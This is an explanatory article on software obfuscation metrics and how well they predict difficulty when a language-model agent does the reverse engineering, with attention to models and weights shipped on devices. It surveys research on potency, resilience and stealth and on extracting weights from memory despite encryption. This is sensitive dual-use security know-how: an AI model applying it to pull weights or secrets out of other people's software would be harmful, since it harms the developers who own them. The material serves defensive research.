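# Obfuscation metrics for deployed AI models when the analyst is a language model

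## What is shipped with a deployed model, and what can obfuscation do for it?

Software obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Companies use it to protect secrets, such as proprietary algorithms or cryptographic keys, in software they give to customers. Malware authors use it to slow down people who study their code. Since 1997, researchers have judged obfuscation by how much it confuses a human reader, how well it resists automatic tools and how much it slows the protected program.

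Two developments put those metrics in doubt. First, developers increasingly ship machine-learning models inside their products, and much of a model's value lies in learned numbers rather than code. Second, the analyst who takes a protected program apart used to be a person with tools, but may now be a large language model (LLM) that operates the tools itself. Most published experiments test LLMs on ordinary programs, so any conclusion drawn from them about protected models is an inference.

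### What reaches the user's machine

A trained model is a long calculation with fixed numbers in it, called weights. The architecture sets the order of the operations, and inference means running the calculation on new input. Core ML is Apple's framework for running models inside apps. Apple's talk for app developers, *Tune your Core ML models* (2021), lists four components of a Core ML model file: metadata such as the author and licence, the interface (inputs and outputs), the architecture, and the "massive array of values" from training. A newer package format stores the weights in a separate file.

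That file needs a runtime to load and run it. A typical one is Google's LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite. Google instructs developers to bundle a model file into the app and install the runtime as a public package, whether the app is for phones, browsers, desktop computers or small connected devices. Qualcomm's *LiteRT overview* explains that when the app calls the model, the runtime parses the file, identifies its operators (standard building blocks such as matrix multiplication) and runs them on the processor or an accelerator chip. Because the runtime is public, an analyst who finds LiteRT in an app can read its documentation, and the developer's own secrets must be in the weights, the architecture or the code around the model.

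That surrounding code prepares the input, such as by scaling a photograph to the size the model requires, and converts the raw output into a usable result. Google's sample program for an image classifier ends by picking the highest of 1,000 scores. A commercial product may process its input and output much more extensively, and the code that does so may be the only inference code the developer wrote.

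Some apps also ship with an encrypted model. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes optional encryption that developers turn on with a compiler flag. According to Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), the compiled model stays encrypted in transit and in the device's storage. The operating system fetches the key the first time the app loads the model, and the decrypted model exists only in memory. A developer who builds a private scheme instead has to include in the app both the decryption routine and some way to get the key.

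Even an unencrypted model may not ship in the form its makers trained. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, points out that many mobile frameworks convert models into inference-only versions, which lack the machinery for further training. An attacker who wants the original has to rebuild it from optimised binary code. The frameworks convert models to make them faster and smaller, and any protection is a by-product.

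### Keeping the model at home

A developer can also keep the program on its own servers and sell access to it. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997) describes this as the most secure option for a small developer whose rival wants her algorithms. Users connect to her site, run the program there and pay a small amount each time, so the rival never has a copy to take apart. Commercial chatbots work this way today. A rival can still send a hosted model questions and train an imitation on the answers, and obfuscating the code would not prevent that.

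Collberg and colleagues identified bandwidth and delay as the drawbacks of hosting. Both still matter, but there are now other reasons to run models locally. Google promotes on-device inference as needing no round trip to a server, keeping personal data on the device and working without a connection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues add that regulations in health care and finance often limit what may leave the local device. Their examples of local models range from text processing in a web browser to pedestrian detection in vehicles.

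A compromise, also from 1997, is for Alice to split the application, running the ordinary part on the user's machine and keeping the valuable part on her own. A model vendor can do the same, but the product then needs a network connection again, which for many buyers defeats the purpose of having it locally.

### The attacker who owns the machine

Once the software is on someone else's hardware, Bob is what security researchers call a man-at-the-end attacker. He controls the machine the software runs on, so he can pause the program, read its memory, change an instruction and start again as often as he likes. For a phone app, he may be any customer who can get past the phone's restrictions. For a model on a factory camera, he is anyone who can open the casing, and for a model on a customer's own server, he may be the administrator.

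Encryption gives a deployed model limited protection against an analyst who controls the machine it runs on. Collberg and colleagues held that encryption works only if decryption and execution both happen entirely in hardware, because otherwise the program must at some point be decrypted where the analyst can reach it. They were writing about Java programs, but the same reasoning applies to a model whose weights are decrypted in memory during inference. Encryption protects the model file in storage and in transit, but not from anyone who controls that memory. The modern hardware solution is the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose memory is meant to be unreadable by the rest of the machine. Tsiatsikas and colleagues accept that this isolation makes attacks harder, but note that numerous studies have found ways around it.

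Obfuscation leaves the program with Bob but tries to make it hard to understand. Collberg and colleagues wrote that Bob will always be able to dissect the application, given enough time and determination. Alice's realistic aim is to make the job too laborious to be worthwhile. Her success depends on how sophisticated her transformations are, how good the available deobfuscation algorithms are (those that turn protected code back into something understandable), and how much time and memory Bob can give them. Ideally, obfuscation would resemble public-key cryptography, where encrypting takes little computation and breaking the encryption takes a prohibitive amount.

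*Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 2001 proof by Barak and colleagues that no universal obfuscator can protect every program in a cryptographic sense. In practice, the survey reports, simple automated analysis often fails against even basic obfuscation, but more resource-intensive techniques easily defeat many schemes, especially when a skilled human directs them. Delay protects best against an analyst with little time. Elastic (2026), a security company, considers that LLMs have reversed the imbalance of effort in the attacker's favour, at least for some transformations.

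### What obfuscators do to a program

An obfuscating transformation must preserve the program's observable behaviour, which Collberg and colleagues defined loosely as what the user experiences. The new version may be slower or larger, but it must produce the same output whenever the original would have finished normally. Collberg and colleagues sorted these transformations into four families.

- **Layout** transformations remove information that only a reader needs. A function with the name "decryptWeights" becomes "a7", and nothing in the shipped program records the old name.
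- **Control** transformations disguise the order and grouping of the steps. An obfuscator can dissolve two procedures into the code that calls them, then cut a new, meaningless procedure out of the end of one and the beginning of the other.
- **Data** transformations store values in unnatural ways. In one of the 1997 examples a counter *i* becomes 8*i* + 3, so that a loop from 1 up to 1,000 runs from 11 up to 8,003 in steps of eight.
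- **Preventive** transformations target the analyst's tools. A program named HoseMocha inserted extra instructions after every return statement in a Java program. The program ran as before, but Mocha, a popular decompiler (a tool that turns compiled code back into something like source code), crashed on it.

Four techniques recur in the experiments with LLMs. One is the *opaque predicate*, a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyst finds hard to deduce. Collberg and colleagues tested whether *x*²(*x* + 1)² is divisible by 4. It always is, because either *x* or *x* + 1 is even, but a tool that misses this has to treat both outcomes as possible, and the obfuscator can fill the impossible branch with plausible but meaningless code.

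*Control-flow flattening* hides a program's structure. Ordinary code consists of blocks joined by branches and loops, from which a reader can infer much about the program's purpose. Flattening puts all the blocks side by side under one dispatcher, which uses the value of a variable to pick the next block, so the links between blocks are no longer visible.

*Mixed Boolean-arithmetic* replaces a simple expression with an equivalent but more complicated mix of arithmetic and bitwise operations. Schrittwieser and colleagues trace the technique to work by Zhou and others in 2007. For example, *x* + *y* equals (*x* XOR *y*) + 2(*x* AND *y*), where the first term adds the binary digits without carrying and the second supplies the carries. Repeated substitutions can turn one addition into a very long formula.

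*Virtualization*, called "table interpretation" in 1997, translates code into a private instruction set and ships an interpreter for it with the program. Anyone reading the code must first work out the instruction set. Collberg and colleagues rated virtualization among the most effective transformations, but also among those that add the most overhead. Each layer of interpretation usually slows the code about tenfold, so they advised keeping it for small or specially sensitive sections. In a model, following that advice would mean virtualizing a decryption routine or a licence check rather than the matrix multiplications, where most of the running time goes. This is an inference from a rule for Java programs, not a measurement on any model.

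All of these techniques rewrite instructions or small pieces of data that instructions use. A weights file is a very large block of data that a standard runtime must be able to read.

### An analyst that is a language model

Human reverse engineers combine static and dynamic analysis. In static analysis, they study the program without running it, using a decompiler or a disassembler, which lists the machine instructions. In dynamic analysis, they run or emulate the program and watch it, often in a debugger that can halt it at any step. An LLM analyst does the same through software that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results.

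*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's analysis of a program as a loop of observation, comprehension and planning. The agent runs a tool or its own script and collects the output, forms or revises a hypothesis about the program (for example, that a certain routine is a cipher), and then plans the next step, such as trying a different tool or running an experiment to test the hypothesis. Two of the test programs kept their real code packed until they ran, and agents waited for the unpacking and recovered the code from memory. A model hidden behind a decryption routine may be vulnerable to the same approach, although the secret in these tests was a short string, not a set of weights.

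An agent's loop suits deobfuscation. The abstract of a talk at Recon (2026), a reverse-engineering conference, describes deobfuscation as a repeated process of recovering some structure, simplifying, and looking again, which seldom depends on a single clever trick. Nishizaka and colleagues add that many protections implicitly rely on human limits such as a small working memory and fatigue over long sessions. An agent can repeat the loop quickly and does not tire, though it has limits of its own.

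In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs two compact programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored everyone's written findings on the same seven points. They compared the LLMs with the ten best participants on each program, ranked by points per unit of time, who averaged 6.7 points on one program and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and 6.0, and Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 6.6 and 6.2. For all three, the statistics rule out a shortfall of more than one point against the best humans. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people had needed 75 and 47.

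The LLMs' scores varied widely, and two of the smaller models scored zero on the first program in all five attempts. The successful ones fetched code from all over the program and rarely looked back, whereas humans kept returning to functions they had already read. Working this way requires space in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Doria and colleagues separately checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of them, depending on the group, were too large when decompiled to fit into a window of a million tokens.

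This was a test of reading ordinary code with static tools only. Neither program was a machine-learning model, and the experiment did not vary obfuscation. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) reports that agents still failed in complex cases involving obfuscation, timing or unusual architectures.

### What the attacker is after

Whether a protection holds depends on what Bob wants. Schrittwieser and colleagues rank an analyst's aims by difficulty, using the example of a program that contains a cipher and a secret key. The easiest is *locating* something, such as the key or the place where the cipher begins. *Extracting* the cipher is harder, because the analyst must also extract everything it depends on. The hardest is *understanding* how the cipher works well enough to look for weaknesses. They say this requires removing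 the obfuscation. Even then, Collberg and colleagues remark, Bob only needs a version that he and his programmers can follow, which need not be close to Alice's source code.

*Reusing* the code requires much less. Pirates who broke the copy protection on digital media sometimes extracted a player's whole decryption routine without working out how it worked, and put it in a counterfeit player that ignored the usage rules. An analyst can even leave the routine where it is and call it while the original program runs.

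The survey predates the concern with shipped models, but its distinctions fit them well. For a model thief, locating the model means finding the weights file or the moment when decrypted weights appear in memory. Extraction may then only require copying, since Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that someone with physical or privileged access to a device can copy the complete model from its storage. Reuse means running that copy in another product, which requires a compatible runtime and correctly prepared input. Obfuscation directly hinders a competitor who needs to understand the code to learn from an unusual architecture or clever pre-processing, but a thief who only wants a working copy can leave most of the obfuscated code unread.

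## How are potency, resilience, cost and stealth defined, and what do they assume?

In 1997 Collberg and colleagues rated obfuscating transformations by their potency (how much they confuse a human reader), resilience (how well they resist automatic tools) and cost (how much overhead they add). A year later they added stealth, or how well the new code blends in. These measures rate the transformation itself, so the ratings are the same whether a thief wants to copy a decryption routine whole or a rival wants to learn from it, even though those tasks are different. Researchers still use all four terms but no longer agree on what they mean.

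### Potency

Collberg and colleagues conceded that any measure of how confusing code is will be vague, because it depends partly on human cognition. They therefore borrowed complexity scores from software engineering. Obfuscation is meant to raise these scores, which programmers normally try to keep low so that colleagues can read and maintain their code.

Call the original program *P*, the obfuscated version *P*′ and the chosen score *E*. The potency of a transformation *T* is then

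*T*pot(*P*) = *E*(*P*′) / *E*(*P*) − 1

A transformation counts as potent if its potency is greater than zero, and a potency of 1 means the score has doubled. Collberg and colleagues deliberately left the choice of score open and listed seven candidates.

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Program length (Halstead) | More operators and operands |
| Cyclomatic complexity (McCabe) | More conditions |
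| Nesting complexity (Harrison) | Conditions and loops placed deeper inside one another |
| Data-flow complexity (Oviedo) | More references to variables from other basic blocks (a basic block is a stretch of code with no branches inside it) |
| Fan-in/out complexity (Henry) | More parameters, and more global data that the function reads or changes |
| Data-structure complexity (Munson) | More array dimensions, more fields in a record, more complex elements |
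| Object-oriented metric (Chidamber) | More methods, deeper inheritance, more links between classes |

The cyclomatic complexity of a single function is its number of conditions plus one, so a function whose only condition checks whether a licence has expired scores 2. If an obfuscator adds three opaque predicates, the function has four conditions and scores 5, so the obfuscation's potency is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5.

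That figure depends heavily on the original program. Adding the same three predicates to a function that already has nine conditions raises the score from 10 to 13, for a potency of only 0.3. The figure also depends on which score the researcher uses. If the licence check contained 60 operators and operands and the new conditions added 12, the potency measured by program length would be 0.2. A potency value therefore means little unless the researcher also names the program and the score.

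The formula misses some changes that plainly hinder a reader. Renaming variables leaves all seven scores unchanged, so the formula gives it a potency of zero, yet the 1997 catalogue rates it medium on a scale of low, medium and high. The catalogue rates removing comments as high. Collberg, Thomborson and Low acknowledged in *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures* (1998) that comments, strings and names hold valuable information that no metric counts. They also noted that a programmer who declares a two-dimensional array usually does so because the data has two dimensions. Turning the array into one long list removes that clue, but lowers the data-structure score. The catalogue's ratings therefore rest partly on judgements about things the formula does not measure.

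An array's contribution to the data-structure score depends on its number of dimensions and the type of its elements, not on how many numbers it holds. An array of a billion model weights is therefore scored as no more complex than a small table with the same number of dimensions and element type. This is an inference from the definition; Collberg and colleagues did not score any machine-learning model.

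### Resilience

The three predicates in the licence check could be as weak as "5 equals 2", which is always false. Cyclomatic complexity would still rise from 2 to 5, and the potency would still be 1.5. But a simple automatic tool can evaluate each comparison and delete the branch that never runs. Collberg and colleagues used this comparison to show that a transformation can be potent but virtually useless, and they introduced resilience to distinguish such transformations from useful ones.

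Resilience combines two kinds of effort. *Programmer effort* is the time it takes to build an automatic deobfuscator that effectively reduces the transformation's potency. *Deobfuscator effort* is the time and memory this tool needs to run. Collberg and colleagues estimated programmer effort from the scope of the transformation rather than by timing programmers, on the intuition that a change to a small part of one procedure is easier to counter than one that runs through the whole program. They classified deobfuscator effort only as polynomial time, which grows moderately as the program gets larger, or exponential time, which soon becomes unmanageable.

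| Scope of the transformation | Polynomial-time deobfuscator | Exponential-time deobfuscator |
|---|---|---|
| Local: one basic block | Trivial | Weak |
| Global: one whole procedure | Weak | Strong |
| Inter-procedural: the flow of information between procedures | Strong | Full |
| Inter-process: the interaction of parts that run at the same time | Full | Full |

The highest rating, *one-way*, lies outside the matrix. It applies when a transformation removes information so that nobody can reconstruct *P* from *P*′. Deleting comments, discarding source code layout and scrambling names are all rated one-way, even though they are among the simplest transformations.

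The predicate "5 equals 2" has trivial resilience, because a tool needs to look at only one basic block to resolve it. A predicate that depends on a value set elsewhere in the same procedure has weak resilience. For full resilience, Collberg and colleagues proposed predicates about pointers, which are variables that hold the location of other data. The obfuscator builds two separate linked structures and keeps one pointer moving around inside each. The two pointers can never meet, but to prove this a static tool has to work out which pointers in the whole program might refer to the same object. Precise versions of that problem are intractable or undecidable. With three such predicates, the licence check has the same potency of 1.5, but full resilience.

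Those ratings concern static analysis in the worst case. Collberg and colleagues pointed out that fast, imprecise pointer analyses already existed, and that an analyst could instead run the program many times and note which conditions always give the same result. This can mislead the analyst, since a genuine test for a leap year may also give the same result in every run.

At least one rating also changed between papers. The 1997 catalogue gives virtualization strong resilience, but a year later, in *Breaking Abstractions*, Collberg and colleagues called its resilience "rather low" because a deobfuscator could replace each private instruction with the code that carries it out. They suggested obfuscating the original code first.

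Time also limits resilience. Collberg and colleagues compared an obfuscated program to an encrypted document with a limited shelf life, because it stays secret only until someone builds a powerful enough deobfuscator. They saw no problem with this for a product whose new releases come out faster than deobfuscators improve. For trade secrets that outlast several releases, they advised other protection, such as running the sensitive part on a server.

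### Cost, quality and stealth

Cost is the extra time and memory that *P*′ needs compared with *P*, rated on a four-level scale. A transformation is *free* if it adds a constant amount (O(1)), *cheap* if it adds an amount proportional to *n* (O(*n*)), *costly* if the added amount grows as *n* to some power greater than one, and *dear* if it grows exponentially. Here *n* is conventionally the size of the input. The ratings assume that the obfuscator inserts the new code at the outermost level of the program, since the same code inside an inner loop would run many times and take far longer.

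These classes describe growth, which is not always what a developer cares about. If a program's running time is proportional to the size of its input, a tenfold slowdown would strictly count as cheap, because the extra time is also proportional to the input size. Yet the catalogue rates virtualization, which slows a program roughly tenfold, as costly. For a model that must answer within a fraction of a second on a phone, the factor of ten would probably matter more than the growth class.

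Collberg and colleagues defined the *quality* of a transformation as the combination of the three measures:

*T*qual(*P*) = (*T*pot(*P*), *T*res(*P*), *T*cost(*P*))

With the feeble predicates, the quality of the change to the licence check is (1.5, trivial, free). With the pointer predicates it is (1.5, full, cheap) at best, and the cost may rise to costly. The three ratings do not combine into a single grade, but the tool that Collberg and colleagues were designing had to choose between transformations. They had it favour those with high potency and resilience for their cost, using numerical weights set by the tool's builder. It would keep applying transformations until it reached the required level of obfuscation or the maximum slowdown the user would accept. Rough ratings are good enough to guide such a tool, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how long a secret will last.

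*Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) introduced stealth. Its example is a condition that tests whether a 512-bit number is prime. The test may resist automatic attack very well, but in most programs it will stick out "like a sore thumb", and a human analyst will go straight to it. The same code can be inconspicuous in one program and obvious in another. Collberg and colleagues found that most conditions in some Java programs were extremely simple, such as a check for a null pointer, and they wanted opaque predicates to look similar. They did not provide a formula or scale for stealth.

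### Six assumptions

The definitions rest on six assumptions. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) disputes most of them, largely with evidence from before LLMs became good at reverse engineering.

Potency assumes that code with higher complexity counts is harder to understand. De Sutter cites Feitelson, who studies how programmers understand code, as arguing that most such metrics rest on intuition rather than systematic testing. Counts of length and conditions also leave out the reader's experience. For compiled software, it is unclear what to count, because the defender has the source code while the attacker has whatever a disassembler or decompiler reconstructs, and different tools can place function boundaries differently. Experiments with human readers, and now with LLMs, can test directly whether complexity counts predict difficulty.

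The split between potency and resilience assumes that human and automatic analysis are separate. De Sutter objects that nobody begins by reading the raw bits of a program, since reverse engineers use interactive tools and override them when their results are wrong. Some automatic attacks fit neither measure. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for the values that lead to a given point in the code, which can reveal a secret without removing the obfuscation. Banescu and others timed such attacks and called the result resilience, although the tools never deobfuscated anything. An LLM analyst fits the division even less well, because it reads code as a person would and also runs the tools.

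A third assumption is that a programmer has to build each deobfuscator. But once someone publishes a tool, everyone can use it. The available tools can determine which attacks are practical. In experiments with professional penetration testers, who break into systems to test them, it mattered that one popular emulator could not correctly run programs with a certain protection against debuggers. De Sutter adds that the scope of an analysis is a poor measure of the programming effort it requires. If a framework offered local, global and inter-procedural versions of an analysis as settings, a programmer could switch between them with almost no effort. If the analyst can write its own tools, even the first version of a tool doesn't require a programmer.

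The one-way rating assumes that deleted information stays deleted. According to De Sutter, this no longer holds as it did in the 1990s, because machine-learning systems can propose names and layouts that help a reader even if they differ from the deleted originals. De Sutter thinks the rating may still make sense for obfuscation built on genuine one-way functions such as cryptographic hashes.

Cost covers only the defender's overhead. Resilience covers the analyst's effort, but expresses it as a scope and a growth class rather than in hours or money. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the time or money it takes and on the value of the secret, and the 1997 measures include neither.

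Finally, the definitions assume that strength doesn't depend on the asset being protected or the attacker's goal. The licence check has a potency of 1.5 whether the attacker wants to understand it, find it or switch it off. De Sutter argues that strength can only be judged against a specific goal and the methods an attacker would use to reach it. This may be the most consequential of the six assumptions for deployed models, because an attacker can copy the weights while reading very little of the code. That is an inference, since De Sutter writes about software protection in general.

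### Measuring against a named attack

Nagra and Collberg had dealt with the missing goal in a 2009 book, which De Sutter summarises. They defined an obfuscation relative to a program, a secret property of that program and an analysis that could reveal the property. The obfuscation is *effective* if the analysis can no longer reveal the property or needs more resources to do so, *ineffective* if the analysis succeeds with the same resources, and *defective* if it succeeds with fewer. A *potent* transformation is effective against at least one analysis in a chosen set and defective against none.

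This definition handles the feeble predicates better. If the secret is which branches of the licence check are real, a tool that evaluates constants can identify them with almost no extra work, regardless of the cyclomatic complexity. The attacker only needs to recover a property close enough to the original. Someone looking for a cryptographic key, for instance, may only need an analysis that narrows the possibilities enough to try them all.

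Nagra and Collberg dropped resilience as a separate measure, since undoing the obfuscation can be one of the steps in an analysis. They also redefined stealth in terms of a detector. *Steganographic* stealth concerns whether the detector can detect that a program contains the transformation, and *local* stealth whether it can locate the transformation. Both are scored as the larger of the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates.

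De Sutter uses an example to show how the new definition of potency can mislead. Suppose an obfuscation cuts the time for one analysis from 10 seconds to 5 and raises the time for another from 2 seconds to 8. An attacker who always picks the faster analysis now needs 5 seconds instead of 2, and one who runs both needs 13 instead of 12. Both attackers need more time, but the obfuscation is not potent under this definition because it makes one analysis easier. The definition also gives no way to rank two potent transformations.

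Few researchers adopted it. Collberg himself still used "resilience" in a 2017 paper with Banescu, applying it to the extraction of secrets rather than to deobfuscation.

### Potency as lost precision

A more mathematical line of work, by Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and collaborators, does allow comparisons. It uses abstract interpretation, a theory of program analyses that work with approximations. For example, an analysis may track the range a variable lies in rather than every value it can take. If the variable can only be between 1 and 5 but the analysis gives 0 to 10, the answer is correct but less precise than it could have been. In this theory, such an analysis is *incomplete* for that program.

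On this view, an obfuscation is potent if it makes an analysis incomplete. In the divisibility test from the 1997 paper, for example, an analysis that tracks only ranges cannot establish that *x*²(*x* + 1)² is always divisible by 4, so its ranges for later variables may widen to allow for the fake branch. The theory orders analyses by the precision of the properties they can express, so researchers can compare obfuscations by the most precise properties that survive them. Later work measured the loss of precision as the distance between the best possible result and the analysis's actual result.

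Completeness is an awkward standard because even a useless analysis can meet it. An analysis that always returns "I don't know" is complete, since it never does worse than it could have. Giacobazzi and others therefore proposed *adequacy* in 2023. An analysis is adequate for a program if it produces more information than "I don't know", and an obfuscation is potent if it makes an adequate analysis inadequate.

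De Sutter finds most of this work remote from practice. It examines whether an analysis succeeds or fails, while real protections aim to delay attacks. It covers only *sound* analyses, whose conclusions hold for every possible run of the program, but attackers use whatever works, including watching a handful of runs. It also takes the position of a defender who knows the secret and can work out the simplest analysis that would expose it, whereas an attacker must spend effort finding that analysis. In one experiment, the most experienced of the professional testers skipped static analysis, assuming the protections would make it too hard, and went straight to dynamic techniques.

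### What researchers measured before LLMs

Obfuscation designers knew that their measures were poor. In *Program obfuscation*, Anckaert, Madou and colleagues (2007) proposed an evaluation suite that combined complexity scores with actual deobfuscating transformations. The proposal for a 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, still described the deployment of software protection as most often "not measurable".

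In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) checked whether such complaints were fair by examining 571 peer-reviewed papers on obfuscation and its analysis. The newest papers date from 2022, so the survey's findings cannot be due to LLM analysts.

Of the 248 surveyed papers that implemented an obfuscation for legitimate software rather than malware, 79% measured its cost, 39% its potency, 16% its resilience and about 8% its stealth. The survey uses its own definitions, in which potency is strength against attacks on the protected secret and resilience is strength against attacks on the protection itself. More than a third of the papers reported no measurement of strength. Complexity scores were the most popular measure of strength, though only 19% of the papers used them.

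Of the 248 papers surveyed, 133 never ran an attacker's analysis method against the protected code, and another 54 ran only one. Eleven of the 41 papers in highly ranked venues also ran none, so weak journals do not explain the omission. Only seven of the 248 papers both introduced a new technique and tested how an attacker might respond to it.

The test programs were often small as well. Of the 305 papers on legitimate software with a set of test programs, 159 included toy programs such as sorting routines or Fibonacci generators, and 90 used only toy programs. A toy program can be a fair test of mixed Boolean-arithmetic, which works within a single function, but it is a poor test of virtualization, or of an attack by symbolic execution, which becomes impractical as programs grow. Researchers also seldom studied the strongest products. De Sutter and colleagues blame this partly on vendors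 whose licences forbid outsiders to evaluate their tools and publish the results.

An untested protection is not necessarily weak, and deobfuscators have also been given easy tests. Feng and Xu (2025), in *DEBRA*, obfuscated selected parts of real-world programs, as developers do in practice. Their samples crashed the deobfuscators they tried and exposed limits that had not appeared in the original evaluations. The older literature may therefore overstate both the strength of protections and the effectiveness of deobfuscators. It also does not address deployed AI models, since none of the kinds of test program that the survey lists is a machine-learning model.

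### Eight replacement criteria

De Sutter proposes replacing the old measures with eight criteria. These apply to whole attack strategies, which include deciding what to try next as well as running individual tools.

| Criterion | Definition | Closest older measure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the attack, the hidden property, the metrics, the tools, the test programs and the mix of protections represent real conditions | None |
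| Effectiveness | How far the obfuscation worsens the results of standard attack steps or raises the resources they need | Potency (2009) |
| Robustness | How little an attacker gains by switching to a special-purpose attack, counting the work of preparing it | Resilience, especially programmer effort |
| Concealment | How hard it is to detect the protection, locate it or learn anything else about it that helps in choosing the next step | Stealth |
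| Stubbornness | How hard it is to undo the transformation, and how completely an attacker can do so, once analysis has shown what to undo | Resilience |
| Sensitivity | How much the results vary with the program, the attack, the protection and its settings, the build tools and the platform | None |
| Predictability | How well one can foresee that variation | None |
| Cost | The effect on performance, and on development work such as testing, debugging and certification | Cost |

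The distinction between effectiveness and robustness depends on what the attacker knows. Standard steps are those an attacker would sensibly try without knowing which protections are present. Special-purpose steps do worse than standard ones on ordinary programs and help only against a particular protection. The distinction may be hard to draw if an LLM agent can identify the protection on its own and adapt to it, though De Sutter does not discuss such agents.

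Stubbornness separates understanding an obfuscation from undoing it, two tasks that the 1997 definition of resilience combined. Finding out that an opaque predicate is always true can be very hard, but an analyst who knows this can remove the predicate with one small edit, and a modern decompiler then removes the dead code automatically. Control-flow flattening is harder to undo because every block leads back to the dispatcher. No simple edit restores the original structure, even for an analyst who understands exactly what the obfuscator did.

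De Sutter also wants researchers to report the *marginal* strength of an obfuscation, meaning what it adds to a program that already has other protections. Developers usually layer several protections, and the 1997 definitions permit layering but do not require anyone to test it. De Sutter uses *efficacy* for strength shown under something like laboratory conditions. Researchers can claim only efficacy if they cannot show that the attack steps are standard and relevant, or if they only compute complexity scores from the defender's own copy of the code. The potency of 1.5 for the licence check would fall into this category.

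De Sutter's framework is better at exposing a bad evaluation than at producing a numerical score. De Sutter expects researchers to assess many of the criteria by argument rather than measurement, and lets them decide which attacks count as standard. The framework is not an independent assessment of the field, since De Sutter also led the 571-paper survey and co-wrote the 2007 proposal, although Collberg and Giacobazzi commented on drafts. De Sutter says the framework does not settle whether complexity scores from ordinary software are meaningful for obfuscated code, and that only more experiments on reverse engineering can.

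## Does potency predict how hard code is for an LLM?

Potency uses complexity scores to estimate how hard code is for people to understand, so researchers can check it by timing people and counting their mistakes. They can run the same check on LLMs. If potency predicts difficulty, the transformations with the highest scores should make code the hardest to understand.

### Complexity scores and human readers

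In an early experiment by Sutherland and others, ten students analysed and modified compiled C programs. The more experienced students did better, but performance did not correlate with the Halstead or McCabe complexity of the source code. *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence that source-code metrics cannot estimate how long an attacker will be delayed if they have only the compiled program.

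*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) compared two transformations with very different potency. Seventy-four students at four universities attacked two Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client. They could run each program and read its decompiled code. Two tasks tested understanding, such as finding the lines that count completed laps. Two others required a working modification, such as making the car never run out of fuel.

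Some students received code with scrambled names, and others received code with opaque predicates. The predicates depended on pointers, a kind the 1997 scheme rates as fully resilient. Renaming left the racing game at 1,215 lines, whereas the opaque predicates and their fake branches tripled it to 3,783. Measured by lines of code, renaming has a potency of zero and the predicates about 2.1. Yet renaming did more to stop students from completing the attacks.

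Potency put the two techniques in the wrong order, although only 26 of the 74 students took part in the direct comparison, and it covers only opaque predicates that a decompiler can process. A plausible reason is that readers can skip a fake branch once they recognise it, but have to work out what the code does when a name they need has been deleted.

Complexity scores also don't account for differences between readers. *The effectiveness of source code obfuscation* (Ricca) reports two experiments in which obfuscation reduced the advantage of skilled and experienced attackers. Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues reused the materials from Ceccato's group with slightly different transformations, and concluded that experience might not help people understand obfuscated code efficiently (*Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*, 2018). Experience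 predicted success in Sutherland's experiment, but it may predict success less well when the code is obfuscated.

The most favourable evidence for potency comes from Regano and colleagues themselves. They gave 152 master's students C programs protected by control-flow flattening, some of which also used opaque predicates to disguise the variable that selects the next block. The students worked from source code because the researchers assumed that a determined attacker can recover something close to it. In this experiment, complexity metrics correlated with the likelihood of a successful attack.

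The two results are compatible because Regano and colleagues compared lighter and heavier versions of one kind of protection, whereas Ceccato and colleagues compared different kinds. A complexity score may therefore show that two layers of flattening and predicates are harder than one, but not whether either is harder than renaming. Data transformations complicate the comparison further. Regano and colleagues cite an experiment by Viticchié and others in which merging variables delayed attacks sixfold, although this adds no conditions to a program.

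*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) separates the effects of names and structure more carefully. Participants read Python and JavaScript code that was unmodified or had meaningless names, misleading names, altered control flow, or changes to both names and control flow. The researchers ran the experiment because it was unclear whether more obfuscation always makes code harder to understand. Some transformations might help, because a reader who cannot rely on names has to follow the logic more closely.

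### Potency and LLM scores on the same code

The benchmark BinDeObfBench, described in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), makes it possible to compare potency with LLM performance one transformation at a time. It applies six transformations, in every possible combination, to 2,092 C and C++ solutions to programming exercises. Level 1 programs have one transformation and level 6 programs have all six.

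The six obfuscations include control-flow flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic and opaque predicates, but not virtualization. Bogus control flow adds branches and loops that don't affect the result. Instruction substitution replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and "immediate move" splits a simple assignment into several steps.

The researchers compiled the programs, stripped out the names and ran a decompiler. They then asked each LLM to write a cleaner version of the decompiled code. The nine models included GPT-4o, Code Llama and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before answering. All nine are now old. The researchers also tested ChatDEOB, a small model given extra training in deobfuscation.

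Two scores measure how close the LLM came to the unobfuscated code. The lexical score counts matching sequences of words and symbols. The semantic score combines a similarity estimate from another language model with the overlap in inputs, global variables, function calls and return values. Decompiled code usually does not run, so the researchers could not just test whether the LLM's version worked.

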